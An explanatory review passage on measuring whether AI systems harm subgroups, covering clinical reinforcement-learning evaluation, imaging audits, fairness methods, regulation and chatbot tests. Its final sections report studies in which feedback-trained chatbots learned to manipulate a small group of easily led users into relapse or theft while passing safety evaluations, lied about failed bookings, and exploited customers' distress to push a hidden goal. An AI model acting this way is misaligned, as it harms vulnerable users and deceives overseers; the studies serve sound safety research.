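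Confounding is the more serious concern. Murray and colleagues list several factors missing from the OVISS data, including which antibiotics patients first received and whether doctors had controlled the source of infection. The study's *E-value*, a measure of how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to explain the whole result, was 1.46. For example, if prompt control of the source made early vasopressin 1.46 times as likely, and lack of control made death 1.46 times as likely, that could produce the apparent benefit even if the timing of vasopressin made no difference.

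Murray and colleagues also question the training rewards, which were −20 for a death and +1 for each reduction in norepinephrine. With these values, enough small reductions could outweigh a death. They suggest checking whether the projected benefit remains when reductions can't outweigh a death. They approve of the study's subgroup analyses, but those analyses depend on the same incomplete records.

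Consistent results across subgroups can be less informative than they look. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, trained a policy for steroid doses on 3,070 patients and divided patients into three bands by severity of illness. The policy's estimated advantage over clinicians was 0.093, 0.099 and 0.092. In a second database, it was 0.111, 0.117 and 0.107. All these figures come from fitted Q-evaluation, whose model can learn one general pattern, such as "less steroid is better," and apply it to every band, even if one band contains hardly any patients whose records support it, so the results for the three bands don't independently confirm each other.

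The fitted estimate of the clinicians' average reward, 1.84, also seems too high for the reward scale. Survival earned +1 and death −1, and the optional daily rewards for improvement could add at most 0.15 a day for up to seven days. Because 38.6% of patients in the first database died, the clinicians' average could not have been above about 1.3. Unless Zhang and colleagues rescaled the rewards, the model greatly overestimated how well patients did under the care they had already received.

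Overlap in the data is also incomplete. Zhang and colleagues' policy recommends using steroids less often, but they excluded patients with no record of receiving steroids. The records therefore can't show how patients fare if they never receive the drugs.

### A policy that stays close to past practice

In *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*, Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) avoided some of these problems by limiting how far their policy could depart from what doctors already did. The policy covers the daily choice of whether to give a drug that removes excess fluid. They sorted patients' conditions into 60 states, and in 36 of them the choice seemed to make little difference, so the policy left it to the clinicians. The policy matched what most clinicians already did in 22 states and went against the majority in the other two.

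The researchers trained the policy on admissions from 2015 to 2018 and tested it on 6,805 from 2019. The effective sample size was about 3,168, and estimated mortality fell from 6.2% to 5.7%, although the 95% interval for the difference just included zero. Among 2,152 hospitalizations that included one of the two disputed states, the effective sample size was 550 and estimated mortality fell from 3.8% to 2.2%. When they removed the rule that left unimportant choices to clinicians, every policy had an effective sample size below 10% of the validation data, so they rejected them all.

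The result for the disputed states is the most useful because it shows where the policy would change care and how much evidence supports the change. But that result could still be wrong. Patients in those states were older and had mild kidney problems, which may be why clinicians gave them the drug only about a third of the time. If clinicians chose patients who seemed strong enough to tolerate the drug, those patients might have survived more often even without it. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that confounding may remain and describe evaluation on past records as only a preliminary step.

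Even with this much overlap, the evidence is weak for some groups. The test data included 126 Asian patients. If their overlap was typical, their effective sample size was about 59, and an estimate of their mortality would be uncertain by about 6 percentage points either way, which is about as large as the mortality rate itself.

### What prospective tests have found

A prospective test applies the policy to new cases and observes what happens. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* describes an experiment for the AI Clinician that presented clinicians with 24 patient scenarios. Such an experiment can measure whether advice changes prescriptions, but not whether patients live longer. *From Protocols to Phenotypes*, a review from September 2026, says most AI models for intensive care are still in development or validation.

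A randomized trial will test whether starting vasopressin earlier is better on average, which is part of the reasoning behind OVISS. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock* describes the trial, called VASSPR, in which hospitals alternate between two strategies. Under one, doctors start vasopressin once other vasopressors reach a dose equivalent to 0.1 micrograms of norepinephrine per kilogram per minute. Under the other, they wait until the dose reaches 0.4. Because the trial doesn't use the OVISS policy, it can't show whether that policy chooses the right moment for each patient.

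Trials of reinforcement learning are easier to run where mistakes do less harm. *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hegde and colleagues, 2026), published in November, reports the results of one such trial, which was large and randomized.

The most direct evidence of subgroup harm comes from a college probability course. In *Off-Policy Selection for Initiating Human-Centric Experimental Design*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2024) studied tutoring software that decides, for each of 12 problems, whether a student should work alone, get a hint or see the solution. They used records from five semesters to choose among four policies for the sixth semester. Standard off-policy methods chose one policy for all students, while the researchers' method sorted students into four groups and chose a policy for each group.

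| Students in the sixth semester | Learning gain with policies chosen by standard methods (95% interval) | Learning gain with policies chosen for each group (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 12 who rushed through the problems | −11.7 (−18.1 to −5.3) | 24.0 (10.2 to 37.7) |
| 6 who overused hints | −19.9 (−72.1 to 32.4) | 31.7 (10.1 to 53.3) |

The learning gain compares exam scores before and after students used the software. In earlier semesters, the average gain was −0.5 in the first group and −1.5 in the second, so both groups appear to have done much worse under the policies the standard methods chose. The other two groups, 122 students in total, had positive gains however the policies were chosen. A pooled average would have given those students most of the weight.

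The groups are very small, and the comparison with earlier semesters isn't randomized. The result for the six students is compatible with a large gain or a large loss. The paper also gives intervals for the earlier averages that don't contain those averages, so some of its figures must be wrong. The paper is reasonable evidence that choosing a policy by its estimated average can hurt a group, but weak evidence about how much.

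The method that chose a policy for each group had too little data, since one group had only 45 students. Gao and colleagues added synthetic records from a model trained on the group's real ones. Synthetic records can smooth out noise, but they can't add information about actions that nobody in the group received.

### Methods that look beyond the average

Keramati and colleagues search past records for groups that a new policy would help or harm. Their algorithm repeatedly splits patients by their characteristics, as a causal tree does, but penalizes groups whose estimated effect is too uncertain. For a yes-or-no outcome, the penalty relies on an upper limit for the standard error:

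√(1/effective sample size − 1/number of records)

In a simulation of sepsis care with 50,000 patients, the new policy was better on average but worse for people with diabetes, and the algorithm found that group. When each patient needed up to 13 decisions, a version of the algorithm without the limit split patients into an average of 26 groups, many of them spurious. With the limit, the number fell to 5.

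The same caution makes the method poor at detecting harm to small groups. For the hospital's smaller group, the limit is about 14 points, so the method couldn't confidently report a 12-point loss. When Keramati and colleagues applied it to real intensive-care records, they didn't allow any group of fewer than 1,000 patients. The training set had 14,971 patients, but the effective sample size for the whole policy was only 147. Their estimate that the policy would raise survival by 2.43 points could therefore easily be off by 6 points in either direction.

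In *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) calculate a lower bound on a new policy's average performance at a chosen level of confidence. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, they use such bounds to limit the chance that an algorithm proposes a policy that performs below a minimum standard. Both guarantees apply to the average over everyone, so a hospital's AI system could pass while harming a smaller group of patients.

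An analyst could calculate a separate lower bound for each group, but large weights make such bounds very loose. Hoeffding's inequality, the simplest tool, puts the 95% lower bound for the larger group about 3 points below its estimate. For the smaller group, the bound is 77 points below an estimate of 58%, which is less than zero and so rules out nothing. Thomas and colleagues use tighter bounds, but *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) notes that exact methods based on importance weighting still need a lot of data. It proposes approximate bounds that use a learned model and need less data, but lack a strict guarantee. For a group with 50 matching records, those bounds would depend heavily on whether the model was right. Strict bounds that are too loose at least fail safely, because a hospital that required a good lower bound for every group would not deploy the system.

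Chandak and colleagues estimate the whole range of outcomes under the new policy, not just the average. For any outcome level v, the estimated share of people at or below it is

F(v) = (1/n) × sum of w over people whose outcome is at most v

From this they calculate the median, the average among the worst-off tenth and other measures, with confidence bounds that all hold at once. This can reveal a policy that raises the average while making very bad outcomes more common. But like LinkedIn's inequality index, the method can't detect a policy that swaps the outcomes of two groups. For a yes-or-no outcome such as recovery, F contains no more information than the average. Taufiq makes the related criticism that such methods predict ranges that don't change with a person's characteristics, and proposes ranges that do.

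*Sensitivity analysis* measures how wrong an estimate could be if the records leave out something important. The E-value does this for one overall result. A small group needs a separate analysis, because doctors may have had stronger unrecorded reasons for treating its members differently.

The most cautious approach allows any amount of confounding. It uses the known outcomes of patients whose treatment matched the AI's choice and assumes that anywhere from none to all of the others would have recovered under that choice. In the hospital's larger group, half the patients received the AI's choice and 73% of them recovered, so the recovery rate with the AI is between 36.5% and 86.5%. In the smaller group, where only 5% received it, the range is 3% to 98%. Taufiq extends bounds of this kind to sequences of decisions and uses them to test digital twins, computer models that predict how a patient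 would respond to treatment. The bounds can prove a model wrong when its prediction falls outside them, but almost any prediction for the smaller group would fall between 3% and 98%.

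## What benchmark scores broken down by group can show

A benchmark is a fixed set of cases with known right answers, so testers can score a system on every case. This avoids a problem with past records, which can't show what would have happened to patients if staff had acted differently. *Disaggregated evaluation* means reporting benchmark scores separately for each group. It reveals performance gaps between groups, but a gap doesn't show that anyone is worse off than under the baseline.

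An AI system with the same benchmark scores at two hospitals can improve diagnosis for a group at one and worsen it at the other. Suppose the system makes the right diagnosis for 90% of patients in a larger group and 80% in a smaller one. At the first hospital, doctors working alone are right for 85% of the larger group and 70% of the smaller, so the AI is more accurate for both groups. At the second, the doctors are right for 85% and 88%, so the AI is 8 percentage points less accurate than they are for the smaller group.

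A more accurate system may also fail to improve outcomes. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) assume that accurate prediction serves every group. They say this assumption is justified when people at higher risk benefit more from the intervention and there is enough of it for everyone who qualifies. Both conditions may be false for the VI-SPDAT, the score used to rank homeless people for housing.

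### Groups that nobody labeled

Testers can only break down scores by characteristics that someone has recorded. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019; longer version 2020) showed that this can hide large differences in performance. A category such as "lung cancer" contains unlabeled types of case, which the paper calls *hidden stratification*, and a model may do much worse on some of them.

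One model for detecting collapsed lungs on chest X-rays had an AUC of 0.87, which means that a random patient with a collapsed lung got a higher score than a random patient without one 87% of the time. The AUC was 0.94 for patients who had a chest drain and 0.77 for those who didn't. A chest drain is the usual treatment for a collapsed lung, so the model was best at finding patients whom doctors had already diagnosed. Untreated patients are the ones in danger, but 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had drains, so the overall AUC mostly reflected treated cases.

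A radiologist discovered this by looking through the model's mistakes. Specialists can also label more detailed categories in advance, but this catches only the failures they anticipate. On hip X-rays, such labels showed that one type of fracture, about 13% of the total, accounted for roughly 7 of the 12 fractures that a model missed. Alternatively, an algorithm can sort the images into clusters. For collapsed lungs, only 17% of the images in a high-error cluster showed drains, compared with 84% in a low-error one. On a set of bone X-rays, clustering found almost no useful groups.

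*Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) used a newer clustering method on chest X-rays and photographs of skin lesions. Accuracy was around 90% for most of the X-ray clusters, but the method consistently found some below 60%. Breaking the results down by 20 recorded attributes revealed no group that low, and the clusters didn't correspond to sex, age or ethnicity.

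Among the skin lesions, the method found a cluster of 721 harmless lesions and 17 cancers on which the model was right only 5% of the time. The method groups images partly by the model's own predictions, and at least 684 of these 738 images must be harmless lesions that the model classified as cancer. Any model that often gives false positives for a rare disease will have a cluster like this. The cluster shows a real weakness, but it doesn't identify a kind of patient for whom the model works badly.

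Clustering can miss failures too. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) notes that developers train image models to ignore irrelevant variation, so clusters based on what a model has learned may not reflect differences in how a scanner produced the image. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) adds that important failures don't always correspond to the information developers have.

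### When better models do worse on many cases

A hospital choosing between models will usually pick the one with the best average score. This choice seems to be supported by many benchmarks, on which models that do better on data like their training data also tend to do better on data from elsewhere. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether this pattern holds for all of the data from elsewhere or only on average.

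For each task, the researchers trained between 710 and 4,200 models on data from some sources and tested them on data from another. They then used an algorithm called OODSelect to search the new data for a large set of cases on which the models that had done better on data from the training sources did worse. They chose the cases using some of the models and checked whether the pattern held for others.

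| Task | New cases | Largest set on which better models tended to do worse |
|---|---|---|
| Find any abnormality on chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 (about three quarters) |
| Recognize toxic online comments | 52,823 | 25,000 (about half) |
| Find tumors on tissue slides from one hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 (about 40%) |
| Recognize animals from a new camera | 6,122 | 1,500 (about 25%) |
| Recognize objects in sketches | 3,929 | 250 (about 6%) |

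Across the X-ray models, accuracy on familiar data had a correlation of 0.86 with accuracy on all the new images, but −0.60 with accuracy on the selected 55,000. Average accuracy can still rise while accuracy on the selected images falls, if the remaining quarter of the images gains more than three times as much per image as the selected ones lose.

This comes closer to measuring subgroup harm than an ordinary performance gap does. If a hospital replaces its current model (the baseline) with one that is more accurate on average, patients in the selected set may still get less accurate readings than before.

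The press account, *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* (Jarvis, 2026), went further than the evidence. It quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, as saying that the best model on average "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data." That could happen, but the researchers measured a correlation across many models. Their cutoff for including a set was a correlation of −0.3, which allows many exceptions, and a correlation doesn't show how many points of accuracy anyone loses.

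Because OODSelect searches for this pattern, it might find it in any data. Salaudeen and colleagues give good evidence against this. Random sets of cases kept the strong positive correlation, and the cases that models most often got wrong showed almost no correlation. The X-ray pattern also held, though more weakly, when they chose the images with one family of models and checked them with another.

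A hospital would still struggle to act on the result, because the algorithm produces a list of images, not a description of patients. One category of lung-lining condition appeared in 68% of the selected X-rays and 61% of all the new ones, too small a difference for a doctor to use in deciding when to distrust the model. The reversal also didn't appear in general-purpose vision-language models, which had a correlation of 0.94 on the X-rays. The researchers warn that this doesn't establish that such models are robust, since they may have been trained on all of these images or on nothing like them. The evidence for the reversal therefore concerns models trained for a single task.

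### How an audit searches for failing groups

Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues (2024), in *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups*, describe an audit method, AFISP, that produces groups a doctor can recognize. The team included staff of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). They tested a model that predicts which hospital patients will deteriorate outside intensive care. They built it themselves, imitating a system used at 19 hospitals, so their findings don't apply to that system. The audit goes like this:

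1. Choose the data, the characteristics and the measure. They used 60,998 hospital stays, 91 characteristics (mostly illnesses) and the AUC.
2. Find the patients for whom the model does worst, using a worst-case measure like the one Li and colleagues applied to warfarin doses. The AUC was 0.986 for everyone and 0.919 for the worst 5%.
3. Set a minimum score. They used 0.944, the overall AUC of a second model that stood in for an existing one. The worst 10% of patients fell below it.
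4. Describe those patients. An algorithm looks for short rules, such as "sepsis and anemia," that distinguish them from everyone else.
5. Test each rule, allowing for the number of tests, and keep the groups that are clearly below the minimum. Thirteen remained.
6. Try a fix and run the audit again. For the group with the lowest score, more training data from similar patients raised the AUC to about the level of many of the other groups.

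The 13 groups had AUCs from 0.81 to 0.93. Each contained at most about 5% of patients. Nine were defined by combinations of characteristics, so an audit of one characteristic at a time would have missed them. An exhaustive search of all 34,716 combinations of up to two characteristics flagged 748 groups, including all 13, but many of the 748 contained nearly the same patients under different descriptions. In a simulation with one planted group, the exhaustive search found the group 95% of the time and AFISP found it 83% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. AFISP runs much faster than the exhaustive search when there are many characteristics.

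The audit tests the groups on the same patients it used to find them, so it probably exaggerates some of the gaps. The minimum score is also the wrong comparison for detecting subgroup harm, because it is the second model's score for all patients. Almost everyone with sepsis looks ill, so any model will be worse at predicting which of them are about to deteriorate. The second model may have done even worse in all 13 groups, in which case nobody would be worse off after the switch. Scoring both models on each group would settle this without any new data.

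The number of cases an audit needs depends on how rare the groups are and how many groups it checks. For example, testers might want to measure the accuracy of a model that is right about 90% of the time to within 3 points in each group, with 95% confidence that every group's range contains its true accuracy.

| Groups checked | Cases needed from each group | Random cases needed if each is 10% of patients | Random cases needed if each is 1% |
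|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 380 | 3,800 | 38,000 |
| 100 | 1,200 | 12,000 | 120,000 |
| 34,716 | 2,300 | 23,000 | 230,000 |

Rarity is a bigger problem than the number of groups tested. Testing 34,716 groups instead of one multiplies the number of cases needed by six, while making a group ten times rarer multiplies it by ten. In the AFISP data, a group with 1% of the patients has about 610, which is enough if it is the only one tested but not if it is one of 100 groups tested. Combining characteristics quickly makes groups rare. Ten yes-or-no characteristics that each split patients evenly would leave about 60 of the 60,998 patients in each combination.

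### Auditing groups that overlap

Checking each characteristic separately can hide a failure completely. Suriyakumar and colleagues give an invented example with 101 people and two models. One model ignores sex and age, while the other raises a person's predicted risk if they are young and raises it again if they are female.

| People | Mistakes, ignoring sex and age | Mistakes, using sex and age |
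|---|---|---|
| 24 young women | 0 | 24 |
| 25 young men | 25 | 0 |
| 25 older women | 25 | 0 |
| 27 older men | 0 | 0 |
| All 49 women | 25 | 24 |
| All 49 young people | 25 | 24 |

The second model makes half as many mistakes overall, and it looks slightly better for women and for young people. But it is wrong about every young woman, because it raises her estimated risk twice when it should not raise it at all.

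Michael Kearns and colleagues called this kind of problem *fairness gerrymandering* in 2018. They proposed auditing a whole set of overlapping groups at once, such as every group that a simple formula can define using the records. To do this, the auditor trains an algorithm to find the group with the largest violation. Kearns and colleagues proved that in the worst case this search is as hard as a learning problem with no known efficient solution, so practical audits rely on methods that usually work but can miss a group. Their standard limits the gap multiplied by the group's share of the population. A limit that allows a 2-point gap for a group making up 10% of people therefore allows a 20-point gap for a group making up 1%.

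*Multicalibration*, which Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed in the same year, corrects predictions as well as auditing them. A model is calibrated if, among people it gives a 30% risk, about 30% have the event. It is multicalibrated if this is also true within each of a large collection of overlapping groups. The algorithm looks for a group and a range of scores where predictions are too high or too low on average, shifts those predictions, and repeats. Each shift reduces the model's total squared error by at least a fixed amount, so the process has to end.

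Calibration within each group matters for a policy that treats everyone above some level of risk. If a score of 30% corresponded to a true risk of 30% in one group and 15% in another, the policy would treat many people in the second group whose true risk is below that level. Multicalibration largely prevents this in groups large enough to check, but even a correct risk estimate doesn't show whether treatment helps.

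### Why gaps between groups can mislead

Pfohl and colleagues object to treating every difference in scores as a sign of unfairness. They analyze several ways groups can differ, and in each case even the best possible model may score differently across groups. A difference in how common a disease is can be enough. For example, a test that behaves identically in two groups can still score differently if half of one group is ill but only a tenth of the other.

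| | Half are ill | A tenth are ill |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients the test flags | 90% | 90% |
| Healthy patients the test clears | 80% | 80% |
| All patients it gets right | 85% | 81% |
| Flagged patients who are really ill | 82% | 33% |

A report could show no gap, a small gap or a very large gap, depending on which row it used. To make the last row equal for the two groups, a developer would have to make the test behave differently in each.

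The way cases enter the test data can mislead in the other direction. Suppose a model catches 95% of obvious cases of a disease and 65% of subtle ones, and each group has equal numbers of both. The model then catches 80% of cases in each group. If doctors overlook the subtle cases in one group, those patients are never recorded as ill, and the model appears to catch 95% of that group's cases. It would seem to work better for that group than for the others, even though doctors miss more of that group's cases. Pfohl and colleagues say that no breakdown of the scores can correct this without an assumption about how the data were selected.

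Pfohl and colleagues advise testers to state what they think causes the groups to differ and then compare each group with a reweighted version of the whole population. In the table's example, the tester would reweight the population so that a tenth of it is ill. Accuracy in the reweighted population would be 81%, the same as in the second group, so the difference in illness rates explains the whole gap in accuracy. When Pfohl and colleagues tried this on US census survey data, people's recorded characteristics explained much of the difference between racial and ethnic groups in predictions of income, but didn't generally explain the differences in predictions of who has public health insurance.

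Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that a model that fits the data badly can pass the reweighting check, because the check measures unexplained differences between groups, not poor performance. The check also doesn't show whether a group is worse off than before. Comparing two systems on the same patients from one group avoids the problem of base rates, since the share of patients who are ill is the same for both systems. Biased selection can still distort that comparison.

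### Comparing each group with a model that ignores it

Suriyakumar and colleagues designed a comparison of this kind for models that use personal attributes such as sex, race or HIV status. Under their standard, *fair use*, every group must get predictions at least as accurate as those of a generic model trained without the attributes, and no group should be able to get better predictions by claiming to belong to another. If a model fails either condition for a group, its members would do better to withhold the information or lie about it.

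To run the test, a developer trains the generic model and compares the two models' errors in each group, using data from people who weren't in either model's training set. The developer assumes that the attributes do the group no harm and rejects that assumption only if the evidence is strong enough. With six groups, comparing each group's results with the generic model takes 6 tests, and checking whether any group would gain by claiming another group's identity takes 30, so the developer has to correct for the number of tests.

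Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022) applied this to six clinical datasets in *When Personalization Harms*, an early version of the work. With the most common type of model, at least four of the datasets had at least one group with significantly more errors. They list 12 such groups out of 28, when chance alone would produce about 3 at the lenient 10% significance level they used. Some of the test groups had only around ten people or fewer, so the overall pattern is more convincing than any single result.

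They also tested a model that predicts deaths among 2,066 intensive-care patients with kidney injury.

| Patients | Error rate using sex and race | Change from the generic model |
|---|---|---|
| Black women | 52.2% | −6.8 points |
| Black men | 34.0% | +5.2 |
| White men | 29.2% | −1.3 |
| Men of other races | 27.9% | +5.0 |
| Women of other races | 25.5% | −1.3 |
| White women | 21.7% | −2.0 |
| Everyone | 28.3% | −0.3 |

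As in the sleep apnea example, someone who looked only at the final error rates would misidentify who was harmed. Black women have by far the highest error rate, but they gained the most from the use of sex and race. Men of other races lost 5 points from it, even though they do slightly better than average. Their error rate would have been 5.6 points lower if they had reported a different race. Later figures show smaller losses for the two groups but the same pattern.

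The simplest remedy is to give the generic model's predictions to any group that the attributes harm. A developer can also train a separate model for a group, which greatly improved predictions for Black women here but raised errors for some groups in other datasets. The developer then needs to test the model chosen for each group on new patients. Passing that test shows only that the group gets better predictions. Suriyakumar and colleagues say their standard assumes that greater accuracy is good for the group, which may not be true if people would prefer a particular answer.

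### What regulators ask for

In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance recommending that manufacturers of AI-enabled medical devices report performance for subgroups defined by patient characteristics, such as sex, age, race and disease severity, and by clinical site and equipment. Including severity and equipment is sensible because the imaging failures were often unrelated to demographics. FDA guidance describes what the agency expects but is not legally binding.

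The European Union's AI Act, which is binding, will require developers of high-risk systems to document a system's accuracy both overall and for the specific groups of people it is meant for, and to pass this information on to the organizations using it where appropriate. Developers will also have to use test data that suits those groups and look for possible biases. An amendment postponed these and the Act's other main duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety laws already cover (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

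These provisions would reveal many performance gaps, provided someone has labeled the groups. But a developer could meet the Act's requirement on group accuracy without comparing any group's results with those of the care it received before. Regulators could largely fix this by also asking for the existing practice or model's scores on the same cases in each group.

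## What tests with simulated users reveal about chatbots

Most benchmark questions have the same right answer whoever asks them, but good advice often depends on the person. A chatbot that gives advice is a policy that chooses each answer based on the user's message and sometimes on notes saved from earlier conversations. It can harm a group by giving everyone the same answer when some people need a different one, or by telling users apart and treating some of them worse. Testers look for such harm by writing profiles of imaginary users. They usually have a language model play the user, grade the chatbot's answers, or both.

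### Advice that is safe for most people

In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) tested how safe a chatbot's advice is when it doesn't know who is asking. They prepared 48 general questions about health and money, based on Reddit posts. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice wrote profiles of clients with low, medium and high vulnerability, covering 14 facts such as income, debt, health and family. Three leading models of 2025, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered the questions without seeing the profiles. OpenAI's o3 model then graded the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, first for a generic user and then for the person in the profile. A 5 means "safe" and a 3 means "somewhat unsafe."

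| Advice | Judge sees no profile | Low vulnerability | Medium vulnerability | High vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health, GPT-5 | 5.08 | 5.36 | 4.54 | 3.03 |
| Health, Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.98 | 5.12 | 4.01 | 2.82 |
| Health, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.06 | 5.33 | 4.18 | 2.88 |
| Finance, GPT-5 | 5.04 | 5.76 | 4.90 | 3.22 |
| Finance, Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.62 | 5.36 | 4.36 | 2.86 |
| Finance, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.91 | 5.60 | 4.65 | 3.04 |

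For highly vulnerable users, the score fell by about two points in every row once the judge saw the profile. An average over all users could hide this drop. If one user in ten were highly vulnerable and the rest had low vulnerability, GPT-5's financial advice would average 5.5, higher than its score without a profile.

One question was how to lose weight without a gym or an expensive diet plan. The chatbot recommended eating a little less, weighing yourself once or twice a week and measuring your waist every two weeks. That is ordinary advice for most people, but the user profile described a 17-year-old who had only recently returned to a healthy weight after anorexia. For her, weighing and measuring could trigger a relapse. The chatbot did advise people with a history of disordered eating to see a professional, but only at the end of its answer.

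A second example is less convincing. A delivery driver with $3,500 of credit card debt asks what to do with a small inheritance, and the chatbot suggests putting all of it into savings while he decides. Kempermann and colleagues object that the card charges over 20% interest while savings earn about 4%. But a month's delay would cost him less than $50, and in the same reply the chatbot recommends paying off expensive debt and ends by asking whether he has any high-interest debts. The test stopped after that reply, so it couldn't show whether his answer to that question would have led to better advice.

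The size of the two-point drop is uncertain. When the judge had a profile, its instructions allowed it to score one point lower for highly vulnerable users and one point higher for users with strong resources, so up to half the drop could come from the instructions. Kempermann and colleagues also acknowledge that they didn't validate the judge against human experts. The direction is easier to believe, because the drop appeared for all three models in both subjects, and cases like the anorexia one are persuasive without a score.

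In a second experiment, the user's message included one, three or five facts from the profile. Kempermann and colleagues chose either the facts professionals considered most relevant or those regular chatbot users said they would be most likely to mention. The two lists mostly overlapped, and which one was used made no significant difference. With five facts, scores for highly vulnerable users rose from about 3 to almost 4. The average gap between the judge's scores with and without the profile shrank from 1.7–1.9 points to 0.7–0.9 in finance, and from a little over 2 points to 1.3–1.4 in health.

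The gap didn't close, but what remains in finance is probably smaller than reported. The reported figures appear to average the size of every difference, whether the score went up or down, so random variation in grading keeps them above zero. For example, the two average scores for GPT-5's financial advice to medium-vulnerability users differed by only 0.14 points, but the reported gap was 0.46. Once this is accounted for, five facts removed most of the gap in finance but only about half of it in health.

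*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) found a similar pattern in 15,555 real health conversations donated by ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Using the same scale, a model acting as judge rated roughly one in five as high-risk, meaning a score of 3 or lower. When the judge also saw what each user had revealed in earlier conversations, that share rose by 13 to 17 percentage points. About a quarter of the conversations that had looked safe were unsafe for the person asking. Fitness advice went from among the safest kinds to among the riskiest once the judge knew about users' medical conditions.

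These users had disclosed the facts in their profiles themselves, which makes the evidence stronger than a test on invented people. However, ChatGPT may not have had access to every earlier conversation when it answered, and the donors were paid crowdworkers, not a representative sample. One of the researchers read 128 high-risk conversations and found a specific fault in each, but that check can't measure how many unsafe answers the judge missed.

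### A chatbot that learned to target a minority

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed that training can produce a chatbot that singles out a small group. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and repeated the following steps until its ratings stopped improving:

1. The chatbot replies to many simulated users.
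2. Another language model plays each user and rates the conversation from 1 to 10.
3. The best-rated sixteenth of conversations count as "thumbs up" and the worst-rated sixteenth as "thumbs down." Training makes replies like the best-rated ones more likely and replies like the worst-rated ones less likely.

In one set of conversations, simulated users told a therapy chatbot about temptations such as gambling, drugs or theft. Most rewarded sound advice, but a minority, as small as 2%, rewarded encouragement to give in. The chatbot also saw notes about each user, which described those in this minority as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. It learned to encourage these users' harmful impulses while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

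A version trained with 10% of such users told a man who had been off methamphetamine for three days to take a small amount to get through the week. When the same message came with notes that described him as open to other ways of handling stress, it urged him not to relapse.

The ratings give the chatbot a reason to tell users apart. Suppose that encouraging a harmful impulse raises the rating by G with an easily led user and lowers it by L with anyone else. If the chatbot can't distinguish the two, encouraging everyone improves its average rating only if

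g × G > (1 − g) × L

where g is the share of users who are easily led. At 2%, G would have to be more than 49 times L. If the chatbot can recognize these users, encouraging only them improves its average rating whenever G is above zero, however few of them there are. Training therefore favors any cue that separates them from the rest.

The cue doesn't have to relate to vulnerability. In one variation, the notes differed only in whether the user liked red or blue, and the chatbot learned the harmful behavior even faster than from notes about gullibility. In another, easily led users and other users started with identical information, so the chatbot had to infer from the conversation which kind it was talking to. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with easily led users and 20% of those with other users. These variations used equal numbers of each kind of user, and Williams and colleagues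 expect the rates to change with the mix.

Standard evaluations did not detect the harmful behavior of the chatbot trained with simulated users, 2% of whom were easily led. Williams and colleagues ran two tests of sycophancy, which check whether a model changes its answers or feedback to please the user, and one test of toxic language. The chatbot scored no differently from the original model, probably because the test prompts contained none of the cues that set off the harmful behavior. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data improved the chatbots' scores on these tests but did little to reduce the harm, even when the examples made up three quarters of the data.

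Even a test on the right population could miss these failures. If easily led users were 2% of the population and the chatbot failed all of them and nobody else, its overall failure rate would be only 2%. A 100% failure rate within the group is the worst case that the e/p bound allows. A random sample of 100 users would have a 13% chance of including none of them. Williams and colleagues suggest inspecting conversations like those used in training, which usually only the developer can do. Models used as judges detected open encouragement of drug use or theft but often missed subtler steering. When the researchers used a judge to filter the training data for a booking assistant, the assistant stopped lying about failed bookings but learned to talk users out of booking.

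The experiment shows that training on ratings can produce targeted harm, but not how often this happens in practice, because the researchers designed the simulated users to reward harmful replies. Similar training also produced harmful behavior in Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters. Ratings from real users helped make a 2025 version of GPT-4o too flattering, though it flattered users in general rather than a targeted few.

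### Newer models with a hidden goal

No published study appears to have repeated the 2% experiment with a current model. The closest follow-up, *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), tested 15 models as customer-service assistants and gave them a goal through instructions instead of training. The researchers first recorded which of two options each model recommended on its own, then told it to promote the other one in an instruction the customer couldn't see. Customers' messages came in pairs that differed by one sentence, such as whether money was extremely tight or not an issue.

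Fourteen of the models followed the instruction, and 12 used a customer's distress or lack of money as an argument. In one example, an airline's assistant always recommended a $420 refund when it was free to choose. When it was told to promote a $150 voucher, it recommended the voucher to a customer who was short of money, "considering how tight things are right now."

Jiang and colleagues measured how much more the hidden goal increased such arguments among vulnerable customers than among their matched counterparts. Across the nine open models, the difference was 10.4 percentage points for lack of money, 6.7 for distress, and −3.4 for customers who said they knew little about the subject. The models therefore used ignorance as an argument less than they used knowledge. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol hardly ever promoted the hidden goal.

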